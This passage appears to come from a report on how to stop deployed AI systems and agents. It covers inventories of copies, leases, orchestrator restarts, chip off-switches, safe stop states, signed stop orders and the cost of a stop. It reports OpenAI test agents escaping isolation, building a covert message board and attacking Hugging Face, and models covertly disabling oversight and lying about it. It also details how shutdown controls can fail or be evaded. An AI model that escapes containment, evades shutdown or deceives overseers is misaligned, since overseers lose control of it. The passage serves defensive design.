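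Asking hosts to stop running a system is therefore a good remedy for harms that depend on volume, such as a campaign of automated fraud calls. It does little against a group that needs only one copy for a week to plan an attack. The decision whether to release the weights matters most for that kind of danger. Barnett and colleagues rate limits on open release as technically ready, so the remaining argument is political, about whether the benefits of those limits outweigh the drawbacks.

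Hosts also differ in how much they know about what they are running. A cloud company that offers an open-weight model by name can withdraw it much as Amazon can withdraw Claude. If a customer has rented machines and loaded the model onto them, the host may not know what is running. To find out, it would have to identify the customer or recognise the workload. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on both kinds of check was progressing too slowly. An inventory should list these two kinds of hosting separately, because a host of the second kind may have to find the model before it can carry out a shutdown order.

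### Decentralised inference

Asking hosts works only if there is a host. In decentralised inference, many people's machines run a model together over the internet, ideally with no company in charge. Most networks that pool chips still have a central part, such as a server that combines the results or an organisation that assigns the work and keeps track of the machines. A stop order can be sent to either. A full peer-to-peer network has neither. New machines can join without approval, other members check their work by cryptographic proof, and if a machine fails, the rest reorganise and carry on. Switching off one machine therefore does little, as in a data centre, and there is no operator to contact.

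Fully decentralised AI was still mostly a goal in 2025, and the best evidence concerned training. Kryś and colleagues describe start-ups that had trained models of around ten billion weights on chips on different continents, though no training protocol was yet fully decentralised. They estimate that companies in the field had raised about $145 million. Work on inference was also under way, and people in the field recognised that they had a "no off-switch" problem with no clear solution.

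Progress in training models across distant sites does not carry over directly to running them. Training can tolerate slow connections because each site works alone for long stretches. In the INTELLECT-1 project, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. When a model is too large for one machine, however, it has to pass intermediate results from machine to machine as it writes. A language model writes one fragment of a word at a time, and each fragment has to go through all the machines before the next can start. If ten machines each hold a tenth of the model and each handover takes 50 milliseconds, a fragment takes half a second and an answer of 600 fragments takes five minutes. Few people would wait that long for a chatbot, but the delay could be acceptable for an agent that works overnight. Small models avoid the delay because each fits on one machine.

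Little public information is available for 2026, and no newer account has turned up that describes a network serving a large model to many users without any central part. The lack of such an account is weak evidence that no such network exists, because its members would have little reason to publish a survey. The potential supply of machines is large. Folding@home, a volunteer project for biological research, drew on about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, although Kryś and colleagues warn against converting that figure directly into capacity for AI.

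Supporters of these networks reasonably want to keep a few large companies from controlling AI, and to let people use private data without handing it over. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall, and they expect the largest cloud companies to keep the lead in the most advanced models. If they are right, decentralised inference will mainly weaken control over open-weight models somewhat behind the best ones. A designer who finds a system on such a network should look for whatever is still centralised, such as the server that assigns the work or the site that distributes the software, and list its operator.

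### What agents add to the list

For a chatbot, a list of the model's copies is nearly enough. An agent also acts through accounts on machines that its developer and host may not know about. Perez notes that the ordinary software around the model is usually several programs. One drives the model, and others connect it to its tools, which in turn use other services. Different companies may run each of these programs and services, and someone can stop the agent at any of them.

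The dental clinics' booking agent shows why the list can be long. The agent has an account for each clinic's calendar, another for sending text messages, and a telephone line. Tomorrow's reminders are already in a queue at the text-message company. The agent may have started a second agent, possibly using a different developer's model, to offer the cancelled appointments to patients on the waiting list. A health insurer's software has read the cancellations and withdrawn approval for the treatments. Halting the first agent doesn't stop the reminders or any second agent, and it doesn't reverse the insurer's decisions.

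The inventory for an agent should therefore list its copies, the accounts and passwords it holds, the tasks it has scheduled, the agents it can start, and the outside systems that act on what it produces. The list of outside systems has no natural end, since the insurer's decision may set off something else. A sensible place to stop is where a person would check the result before acting on it.

Agents can also form connections that no inventory lists. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant to keep the roughly 1,200 agents in the test isolated from one another, but according to Perez, they found a way to communicate, set up a message board and reached the open internet, and 700 of them joined the attack. An inventory drawn up before the test would have listed the agents with no connections between them. Stopping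 only those seen attacking Hugging Face would have left the others running and the message board in place, with whatever the attackers had written on it.

Companies that buy agents will often struggle to fill in the list from published documents. Perez cites a review that found no public information for 135 of 240 safety items across 30 deployed agents. Most developers disclosed almost nothing about how to oversee or stop their agents. A buyer can ask for the information before signing, when the seller still has a reason to answer.

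### When the stop has to work

A copy that is easy to stop on a normal workday may be impossible to stop on a holiday, so the inventory also needs a second list of the circumstances in which stopping each copy might fail.

For each place where the system runs, the list should name a person who can be reached at any hour, including nights and public holidays, and a second person in case the first does not answer. Emergencies can happen outside office hours, as when Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic after five on a Friday afternoon. A large developer can find staff at that hour, but a company with 40 dental clinics probably has nobody at work who knows the password.

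A lost connection defeats any stop that travels as a message. If a storm cuts off a factory, the model on the factory's own server carries on, and headquarters can neither halt it nor see what it is doing. Somebody on the site needs the means and the permission to act. (A lease is the usual engineering answer.)

An intruder who takes over the administrators' console for the control system can block a shutdown or order one for a whole company. In the experiments that Perez cites, models have covertly disabled the mechanisms that oversaw them and denied it when asked. An AI system that can edit its own entry in the inventory can make the inventory useless. Administrators should keep a copy of the inventory where the system has no account, and each important place where the system runs needs a second way to stop it that does not depend on the same console.

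A cloud company that hosts the system may refuse to shut it down because it thinks the alarm is false, fears a lawsuit from customers who would lose service, or answers to a government that wants the system to keep running. The inventory can record each host's country and contractual obligations. It can also record who supplies the host's building, power and network, in case the host will not act.

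A list based on sales records leaves out the developer's own use. Employees may work with a model before the public has heard of it, sometimes with fewer safeguards. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for its July test, and the damage reached another company even though no outside customer had bought anything. Every internal copy needs an entry from the day it first runs, including copies made only for an experiment.

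The inventory for a test has to cover what the system could reach if the isolation failed. With very little effort, a developer could help outsiders such as Hugging Face trace an intrusion by publishing the network addresses its tests use and a staffed emergency number. This would not always work, because an agent that has broken into one machine can launch its next attack from there.

### Adding up the coverage

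With the list complete, a designer can estimate how much of a system a stop would reach. For each place, multiply its share of the system's use by the fraction of that use that would stop, and add up the results:

coverage = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ,

where s is a place's share of use and f is the fraction that stops there.

A hypothetical model has 70 percent of its use on the developer's service, 12 percent on one cloud, 8 percent on a second cloud, 9 percent on customers' private servers and 1 percent in unknown places. If everyone cooperates, only the unknown copies keep running. With partial cooperation, the first cloud stops at once, the second waits for a court order, and customers responsible for two-thirds of the use on private servers comply. In the third case, the developer acts alone.

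| Place | Share of use | Everyone cooperates | Some cooperate | Developer acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| First cloud | 12% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Second cloud | 8% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Customers' servers | 9% | 9% | 6% | 0% |
| Unknown | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Coverage** | **100%** | **99%** | **88%** | **70%** |

The developer cannot get from 70 to 99 percent by improving its own controls, because everything in that gap belongs to somebody else. A law limited to copies the developer controls, as California's SB 1047 was, would guarantee only the figure in the last column. In the middle case, the developer should first seek an agreement with the second cloud, which would add 8 percentage points, whereas tracking down every reluctant customer would add 3 and probably take much longer.

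The figures also change with circumstances. On a holiday night, customers who are willing to cooperate may be asleep, so the best case falls from 99 percent to 90 percent until morning. The unknown share is necessarily a guess, and if it is really 5 percent, coverage cannot exceed 95 percent even with full cooperation.

When the developer acts alone, its users can also move to the two clouds, which still offer the same model. If a third of the blocked use moves there, total use falls by about 47 percent rather than 70. The clouds might not have enough spare machines for so many new customers, but a determined attacker could still get in, because a single customer needs little capacity. Asking the clouds to refuse new customers for the model may be easier than asking them to switch it off, and it would prevent much of the movement.

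Finally, use is a good measure of danger only when the danger is spread evenly across users. If the model has started giving harmful medical advice, stopping 88 percent of its use prevents roughly 88 percent of the harm. But when the emergency is a criminal group with a stolen copy, all the danger lies in the unknown 1 percent, and coverage of it is zero in every column.

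## Making a stop reach every copy

The coverage figures above hold only if a company that agrees to stop its copies succeeds in stopping them. This is hard because engineers design online services to survive the loss of a machine or even a whole data centre, and the software that repairs breakdowns responds to a deliberate shutdown as if it were a breakdown.

### The layers of control

People can stop a hosted AI system at any of several layers. Requests reach the model through a gateway, the software that checks who is asking and passes the request on. Behind the gateway, a program called an orchestrator launches copies of the model and replaces any that fail. The copies run on machines in a cloud account, exchange data over a network, compute on specialised chips and draw electric power. An agent also holds credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other services.

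The times below are rough estimates for a well-prepared operator.

| Layer | Speed | Precision | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Seconds | One customer, model version or type of request | Every request that passes through it | Users see errors, and agents carry on with actions already under way |
| Agent's credentials | Seconds to an hour | One agent or one account | Every service that accepts the credentials | Jobs stay half done |
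| Orchestrator | Minutes | One model or version | Every copy it manages | Copies lose unsaved work |
| Cloud account | Minutes to hours | Everything in the account | One company's machines at one host | Monitoring and unrelated products may go down too |
| Network | Seconds to minutes | One machine or a whole site | Traffic on links the operator controls | Copies keep computing where nobody can watch them |
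| Chip (not yet available) | Hours to days | A whole chip, whatever it is running | Any chip with the device built in, even a stolen one | All other work on the chip stops |
| Electric power | Seconds, once someone reaches the breaker | A rack or a building | Every machine on that supply | Logs may be lost |

The upper layers are precise because their software keeps records of customers and models, whereas a circuit breaker cuts off everything on its circuit. The lower layers are harder to get around, because even a privately started copy that receives no requests through the gateway needs electricity.

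Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent, from the model down to the power supply, and using any one of them alone leaves something running or unrepaired. If the deployer shuts down the server that runs the agent's program, someone can start the program again elsewhere. If the developer stops the model, the program keeps running and the requests it has already sent to other services go ahead. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need.

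Operators can also block the channels that agents use to communicate. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the OpenAI agents communicated through a shared store of software components, which OpenAI had intended them to read but not modify. Blocking them from writing to that store would have closed the channel without halting any agents.

### Why stopped copies come back

An orchestrator such as Kubernetes, which many cloud services use, works to keep a target number of copies running. If the operator has set the target at 500 and an engineer kills 100 copies, the orchestrator will soon start 100 more. The total may even rise above 500, because the surviving copies become busier and many services automatically raise the target when demand per copy goes up.

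The engineer has to change the target to zero and switch off automatic scaling, along with any deployment tool that would restore the old target from a saved configuration file. Setting the account's allowance for new machines to zero gives some protection against forgotten tools.

Large services usually run in several regions, each with its own orchestrator. If engineers stop only the copies in Frankfurt, the service redirects their users to Dublin and the system keeps running. Before removing any copies, the engineers should therefore set the gateways in every region to refuse requests for the model. The refusal has to be unambiguous, because software that receives a vague error tends to try again. An agent's program may also switch to another tool or send the task through a different channel, as Perez points out, so the agent's owner has to block those alternatives too.

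Queued work, such as tomorrow's reminders from the dental clinics' booking agent, survives all of this. Holding a queue is better than emptying it, because someone can then inspect the jobs and release the harmless ones. Each job also needs an expiry time, or patients may receive reminders for last week's appointments when the queue restarts.

The order of these steps matters. If the firm that sells the booking agent starts by killing its 20 copies, the orchestrator will start replacements, which will log in to the clinics' calendars and keep cancelling appointments. If the firm first revokes the agent's calendar credentials, the copies will keep running but can't cancel anything, and the engineers will have more time to hold the queues, close the gateways and set the target to zero. They should save the logs before switching off any machines. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers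 to preserve the model's weights and operating records after a stop but, according to Perez, it doesn't specify an order for applying its measures.

A revoked credential can also keep working for a while. Many services give an agent a temporary pass and then check only that the pass is genuine and has not expired, not whether the issuer has revoked it. A pass that lasts an hour may therefore work for up to an hour after it is revoked. The issuer can make passes expire sooner, or the services can check each pass against a list of revoked ones. The agent must also lose the right to request a new pass, or it will get another.

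### How long a lease takes to stop a copy

A temporary pass is a simple form of lease. Suppose every copy of a system has to renew its permission to run every 10 minutes, with the renewals spread evenly over time. After the operator revokes permission, each copy keeps running until its current pass expires, which takes 5 minutes on average and 10 at most. After 3 minutes, 70 percent of the copies are still running. A copy of the booking agent that cancels six appointments a minute would cancel another 30 on average, and 60 in the worst case.

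Shorter leases reduce this delay but require the renewal service to handle more requests. With 60,000 copies, a 10-minute lease means 100 renewals a second, and a 10-second lease means 6,000. If copies renew only at the last moment, even a brief fault in the renewal service will stop any copy whose lease runs out during it.

Operators can create a margin by making the lease longer than the interval between renewals. If a lease lasts L minutes and copies renew every R minutes, then:

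- longest delay after revocation = L
- average delay = L − R/2
- longest renewal outage that stops nobody = L − R.

A copy with a 20-minute lease that renews every 10 minutes can survive a 10-minute outage, but it runs for an average of 15 minutes after being revoked. A 12-minute lease renewed every 2 minutes survives the same outage and cuts the average delay to 11 minutes. More frequent renewal shortens the delay only up to a point, because a system that can survive a 10-minute outage will always contain copies that run for at least 10 minutes after revocation.

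Because of this delay, a lease works best as a backstop for copies that a direct order to stop fails to reach, not as a substitute for the order. The gateway or the services that an agent uses should check the lease, each by its own clock, because a modified copy could skip a check that it was supposed to run itself.

### When the renewal service fails

If the renewal service is down for longer than the margin allows, the copies do what the designer chose earlier. They either stop, even if nothing is wrong with them, or keep running, even if somebody is trying to revoke them.

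A simple calculation helps with the choice. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous during the outage, M the harm if it then keeps running, and F the cost of stopping it needlessly. Stopping is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

If a missed stop would be 99 times as harmful as a false one, the copies should stop whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 percent. If both errors would be equally harmful, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and the copies should nearly always continue.

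Older industries have often chosen to stop when an expected signal is missing. British train drivers were once warned by small explosive charges that went off under the wheels. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, as Perez recounts, a driver who heard the explosion and then saw no signal had to treat the missing signal as a danger signal. Many process plants similarly move towards a safe state when they lose power or a signal. Such rules suit a train that can safely stand still while someone investigates, but they are a bad model for software that a hospital depends on from minute to minute, unless the hospital has a fallback.

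The probability p also depends on the rule, because attackers will learn it. Attacking the renewal service can keep a revoked system running if the rule lets copies continue during an outage, or shut the system down for every customer if the rule makes them stop.

A designer can give different answers for different parts of the system. During an outage, the booking agent could still look up appointments but lose the ability to change them. An agent that handles money could keep preparing payments but leave them for a person to send.

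Backup renewal servers make outages rarer, but a server that has lost contact with the others may miss a revocation and keep renewing leases that the operator has cancelled. The usual solution is for each server to renew leases only while it can reach a majority of the group.

### Off-switches inside the chip

The methods so far need a cooperative host, or at least services that will reject the agent's credentials. A lease built into the chip could also stop machines whose owners refuse to cooperate. CNAS (2024), the think tank behind the chip proposal mentioned earlier, would put the lease in a hardened security module that also checks the chip's firmware.

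Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces the single module with thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, scattered across the chip. Each block controls some simple but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data, and performs it only while it has an allowance left. The allowance works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero.
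2. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser uses a private key, a secret number, to sign a licence for that random number.
4. The block checks the signature with a matching public key built into its circuits, and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

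Each licence is tied to a new random number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The public key can check signatures but not create them, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds nothing that would help forge a licence. Petrie chose an expiring permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

The large number of blocks is the main protection against tampering. An attacker who wants a working chip has to disable most of them without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on NVIDIA's H100 chip.

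This is a good design for stopping someone from secretly running a large computing cluster, but it would be a clumsy way to halt one faulty system. The blocks can't detect which model the chip is running, so refusing a licence also halts every other job on it. Petrie leaves licences for particular models to future work. He also suggests that licences last for days, in case the network fails, so a refused chip would keep working until its allowance ran out. Since the allowance counts operations rather than minutes, a chip running at half speed would keep working for twice as long. Cutting the power even briefly would wipe the allowance, but someone would first have to find the machine.

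Scale is another limitation. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, but a single server with eight chips can hold a very large model. A thief who needs only one copy could concentrate on defeating the blocks in those eight chips, or use older chips that have none.

An attacker who stole the keys that sign licences could issue unlimited licences, and one who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. Petrie's remedies include encrypted backups in different places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must cooperate to use a key. NVIDIA objects that kill switches "create single points of failure". Spreading out the keys would reduce that risk, but a design error in the blocks could still stop legitimate owners from using their chips.

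Petrie reports no prototype, and others who have assessed such devices agree that they are a long way off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms from currently deployable to speculative. It rates a cloud provider's power to suspend a customer as deployable now. Chip off-switches and remote disablement are rated as still requiring research and development, meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Joint control of training runs by several parties is rated as speculative. Barnett and colleagues reached much the same view in 2025, rating data-centre controls as ready and hardware controls as not ready.

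Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to matter. If chip companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the mechanisms would have become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding the licence check to existing chips through an update to firmware, the basic software built into a device. This version might be quicker to introduce, since chips with certain fairly common security features could perhaps support it within a year. Petrie now warns that sophisticated physical attacks might defeat it by targeting a single point of failure.

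Ansari also describes a milder scheme in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. An hour's work would then take about four days, which would make the chip nearly useless for AI but may leave enough capacity to save files and shut down properly. Until chips with any of these designs are common, a shutdown mechanism has to rely on credentials, gateways and hosts.

### What counts as a safe state

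A stop that reaches every copy within a second can cause harm if the copies are in the middle of a task. Machine builders have long dealt with this problem. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, and each has a rough equivalent for an agent.

| Category | Machine | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power | Revoke all credentials and kill every copy at once |
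| 1 | Controlled stop, then removal of power | Accept no new jobs, complete or reverse the current step, then revoke and kill |
| 2 | Controlled stop with the power left on | Pause the agent and leave its access in place |

An emergency stop on a machine has to cut power to its moving parts, either immediately (category 0) or after a controlled stop (category 1). The same rule makes sense for agents, because a paused agent with working credentials can start again whenever something triggers it. Kubernetes already performs a simple category 1 stop: it signals a copy to shut down, waits up to 30 seconds by default, and kills the copy if it is still running.

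A controlled stop can take a lot of planning. Designers of chemical plants decide the order of shutdown in advance and assign it to several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms first. If a reading still crosses a fixed threshold, sensors and valves automatically bring the plant to a defined safe state, with relief valves and physical containment as backups. The American aviation regulator also allowed for a controlled stop when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. The order took effect immediately, but aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing.

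A machine can also be dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Perez uses the case to argue that a stop has to include securing whatever has been stopped. For an AI system, that means asking what harm the system was preventing while it ran. For instance, if a bank halts the agent that screens payments for fraud, the payments must wait for another check.

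The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", but Perez finds that no law or standard in his survey, including the Act, explains what that means for an agent. Deployers therefore have to write their own definition for each kind of job the agent does.

### An agent halted halfway through a job

Suppose an agent is paying a supplier's invoice for £8,000. It marks the invoice as in progress, sends an instruction to the bank, waits for confirmation and marks the invoice as paid. If the stop comes before the instruction goes out, only the "in progress" mark needs correcting. If it comes between the instruction and the confirmation, the company doesn't know whether the money has left its account. An agent that restarts later may see that the invoice isn't marked as paid and pay it again.

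Payment software can prevent this by attaching a unique reference number to each instruction. The bank carries out only one instruction with that number, so sending the instruction twice does no harm. If the bank doesn't offer this protection, the safe state is that nobody retries the payment until a person has checked the account.

Databases can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent stops partway through, the database discards the unfinished changes, so even a category 0 stop is harmless.

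That protection doesn't extend across separate systems. When the booking agent transfers a patient to another clinic, it may delete the appointment from one calendar before adding it to the other. If it stops in between, the patient has no appointment. If it adds the new appointment first, a stop at worst leaves the patient with two, which a receptionist can sort out with a phone call. For longer jobs, such as rewriting 100,000 patient records, the agent's program should record each step and how to undo it.

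A controlled stop gives the agent more time to act, which is a disadvantage if the agent's judgement is the problem. It also seems to conflict with revoking the agent's credentials first. Using ordinary software to tidy up avoids both problems. The operator revokes the agent's credentials immediately, and a simple program goes through the record of unfinished steps and completes or reverses each one. The program's credentials should cover only those steps. The program takes work to build, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed.

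### Checking who sent the order

An impostor who can stop a hospital's software has an easy way to attack the hospital. The agent described earlier, which shut itself down for a stranger, identified its owner mainly by the display name and the tone of the conversation, without checking further.

A stop order should go to the gateway, the credential service or the orchestrator, which can verify the sender without relying on the model. It should never be sent in text that the model reads, because anyone who can email the agent or give it a document can write "shut down now".

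These programs can check a digital signature, as Petrie's security blocks do. The signed order should name the system, the scope of the stop and the time, and include a number that the recipient accepts only once. Without that number, an attacker could record a genuine order and send it again months later. Replies need signatures too, or an intruder could report that a system has stopped when it is still running.

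Signatures don't protect against someone who has stolen a key or works for the company. It is sensible to require two keys for a stop that affects every customer, and only one for a narrow stop, such as suspending the agent at one clinic. But the second keyholder may not answer the phone. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the unsolved problems of joint control over training runs, and they are a worse problem for an emergency stop, where minutes count. One compromise is to let a single keyholder order a wide stop that lapses after, say, an hour unless someone else confirms it.

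An attacker can stop a leased system by blocking its renewals, without forging anything. Authentication prevents someone from forging renewals to keep a revoked system running, but it doesn't prevent blocking. A designer who relies on leases therefore has to protect the connection to the renewal service as carefully as the keys.

Attackers can also target the shutdown equipment itself. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant that press reports placed in Saudi Arabia. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Barnett and Scher raise a similar worry about their proposed global Off Switch. They leave open how to secure it against human hackers or against a misaligned AI that uses it to shut off other AI activities.

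### Keeping the controls out of the system's reach

Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, and Perez concludes that instructions and training alone can't reliably enforce a stop. The tests don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach is still worthwhile, because it also protects against an intruder who has taken over the agent and against an agent that changes a setting by mistake.

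The agent's accounts should have no permission to change the target number of copies, issue credentials, extend leases or edit the logs. The people who operate the stop should use separate accounts, on machines the agent can't access. The agent should also have no indirect way to make these changes. For example, an agent that can't change the target itself could still do so by starting a second agent that can, or by editing a script that an administrator runs every night.

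This is easy to arrange for the booking agent, which doesn't need access to the software firm's cloud account. It is much harder for agents that manage computer systems, because the company may have bought them to launch copies and issue credentials. Such an agent can manage other systems, but its own copies should run in a separate cloud account that it cannot administer. To confirm a stop, the company also needs evidence that the agent does not produce, such as the bank's record of incoming requests or the host's count of running machines.

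## Lowering the cost of a stop

An operator who can shut down every copy of a system may still decide that doing so is too disruptive. The disruption is certain, whereas the harm a stop would prevent may never happen, and the operator often has to weigh the two with only an hour's evidence. If a stop causes less disruption, the operator can justify it on weaker evidence.

### When a stop is worth its cost

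Suppose that a stop costs C. If the alarm is true and nobody acts, the harm will be L. The stop prevents a share r of that harm, since some damage usually happens before it takes effect. If the alarm is true with probability p, the stop prevents an expected harm of p × r × L, so it pays when

p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (rL).

(The earlier rule for leases counted only the cost of needless stops. Here the operator pays C either way, because customers lose the service even when the alarm is true.)

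In a hypothetical case, a stop costs $50 million and would prevent 80 percent of a possible $1 billion in harm. Stopping is worth the cost if the alarm is more than 6.25 percent likely to be true. If a fallback cuts the cost of a stop to $5 million, the threshold falls to 0.625 percent.

The fallback can make a stop worthwhile even when an alarm has only a 3 percent chance of being true. Without the fallback, a stop would cost $50 million and prevent an expected $24 million of harm, so a sensible operator would leave the system running and accept an expected loss of $30 million. With the fallback, a stop costs $5 million and leaves $6 million of expected harm, for a total of $11 million. The fallback therefore reduces the expected loss from that one alarm by $19 million.

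Companies rarely bear all the harm their systems do. If the developer pays the full $50 million for a stop but would bear only a tenth of the harm, its threshold for stopping the system is 50 / (0.8 × 100), or 62.5 percent. It would leave the system running even if the alarm had a 60 percent chance of being true. Making the developer liable for all the harm would bring the threshold back to 6.25 percent. Using the fallback to cut the cost of a stop to $5 million would have the same effect, and engineers can build a fallback without new legislation.

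The formula treats all harm as money, which works poorly for irreversible harm. A company can restart a system the next day, but nobody can reverse a death or recall a published recipe for a pathogen. Stopping also gives people time to check whether the alarm is correct. Both are reasons to stop at a lower probability than the formula gives.

Repeated false stops are a reason for more caution. Among alarms right at the 6.25 percent threshold, 15 out of 16 are false, and at 0.625 percent, 159 out of 160 are. Each of those stops may be worthwhile on its own, but customers who experience dozens of them will leave or find ways around the mechanism, and staff will start to dismiss alarms. C therefore rises with every false stop.

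In practice, operators can't reliably tell an alarm with a 2 percent chance of being real from one with a 6 percent chance. This is another reason to make stops less disruptive, because an unnecessary stop then does less harm.

### What makes up the cost

The table divides the invented $50 million among the people who would bear it.

| Part of the cost | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $5 million | Developer |
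| Customers' interrupted work | $30 million | Customers |
| Danger where essential services depend on the system | $5 million | Patients, passengers and others |
| Lost trust | $7 million | Developer |
| Restart labour | $3 million | Developer |

A stop often costs a developer less revenue than its average earnings suggest. A developer that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $2.3 million an hour, but subscribers have already paid for the month, and many other users will ask their questions later. Customers' losses grow unevenly as the stop continues. A law firm barely notices an hour without its AI research assistant, but may miss a court deadline after a week.

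The $5 million figure for danger is a placeholder. If a hospital uses the system to check drug doses, no sum of money can capture the danger, and the hospital needs a fallback whatever result the formula gives. Lost trust is also hard to measure, since customers who leave after a stop may have been about to leave anyway. Restart labour includes working through the backlog and correcting jobs that stopped halfway.

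In this example, only $15 million of the cost falls on the developer, so its threshold is 15 / 80, or about 19 percent, rather than 62.5 percent. More generally, a company's threshold is the right threshold for society multiplied by the company's share of the cost and divided by its share of the harm. The developer here bears 30 percent of the cost and 10 percent of the harm, so its threshold is three times as high as it should be.

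### What outages have cost

We found no public estimate of what deliberately stopping a large AI model cost its users. Accidental outages are the closest substitute.

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), by Parametrix, a firm that models and insures outages, puts the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Healthcare lost $1.94 billion, finance $1.15 billion and air travel $860 million, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The average loss was $44 million per company, but Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) gives a range from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines.

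These figures probably overstate what it would cost to stop an AI model. When the computers crashed, all their software stopped working, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, whereas withdrawing a model leaves everything else running. The differences between industries are more likely to apply to an AI shutdown than the total is. The estimate is also modeled and omits smaller companies.

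Amazon's cloud outage of 20 October 2025 resembles a stop more closely, because the service failed centrally and came back without repairs to customers' machines. Two automated systems had tried to update the same data at once. Actuarial Review reports that the outage disrupted more than 70,000 organisations for up to 12 hours. The cyber risk firm CyberCube estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million, with the low end more likely (Insurance Journal, 2025).

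Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the CrowdStrike losses. If the same share was insured here, the total loss was between $190 million and $5.8 billion, which is too wide a range to plan with. A cloud outage also stops websites, payments and databases, so it too should cost more than the loss of one model.

The most relevant outage has no cost estimate. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026, and each recovered within about three hours. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* quotes an analyst who lists lost revenue and delayed decisions among the likely effects but gives no figure.

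Such interruptions have become common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* summarises a count of days on which user reports of trouble with an AI service exceeded ten times their usual level. Four major services had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Customers who already put up with this many failures could presumably tolerate an occasional safety stop of an hour, but the count doesn't show whether they could tolerate one that lasts for days.

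In 2023, Italy's data protection authority caused ChatGPT to be unavailable in the country for about a month, and researchers measured how this government stop affected programmers' work. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The output of those in Italy fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same two economists, found no systematic fall in output among experienced programmers, while less experienced ones produced more and better code without ChatGPT.

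Other studies found that the ban did some damage. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that access to ChatGPT raised programmers' productivity by 6.4 percent. Research described by WashU (2023) found that the ban reduced Italian firms' productivity and affected how investors valued them. These results suggest that losing a chatbot was a modest setback for most programmers in 2023, but they are weak evidence about companies that have since handed whole jobs to agents, because the programmers could still write the code themselves.

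### A ladder of stops

The most direct way to lower the cost of a stop is to stop less of the system. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a graduated response for AI developers, with five kinds of restriction that they can combine. The table applies these to the dental clinics' booking agent.

| Kind of restriction | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By user | Suspend the clinics where the agent has misbehaved | The fault may appear next at a clinic nobody suspected |
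| By frequency | Allow each clinic five changes an hour | A few wrong changes still get through |
| By capability | Let the agent read the calendar but not cancel anything | The agent may reach the calendar through another tool |
| By use | Bar the agent from handling surgery appointments | The developer may not know what each customer uses it for |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the agent everywhere | Clinics without a fault lose the service too |

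The cost formula can show when a full shutdown is worth its extra cost over a partial one. Suppose that blocking one capability costs $2 million and prevents 30 percent of the harm, while a full shutdown costs $50 million and prevents 80 percent. If the possible harm is again $1 billion, blocking the capability prevents up to $300 million of it, so it is worth the cost when the probability of harm is above 2 / 300, or about 0.7 percent. The full shutdown costs $48 million more and prevents up to another $500 million, so it is worth the extra cost only when the probability is above 48 / 500, or 9.6 percent.

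The narrow stop lets the developer act on alarms that would never justify a full shutdown. It also raises the threshold for a full shutdown from 6.25 to 9.6 percent, so the developer needs one less often. O'Brien and colleagues reach the same policy without the arithmetic, setting a low threshold for gentle responses and a high one for severe responses.

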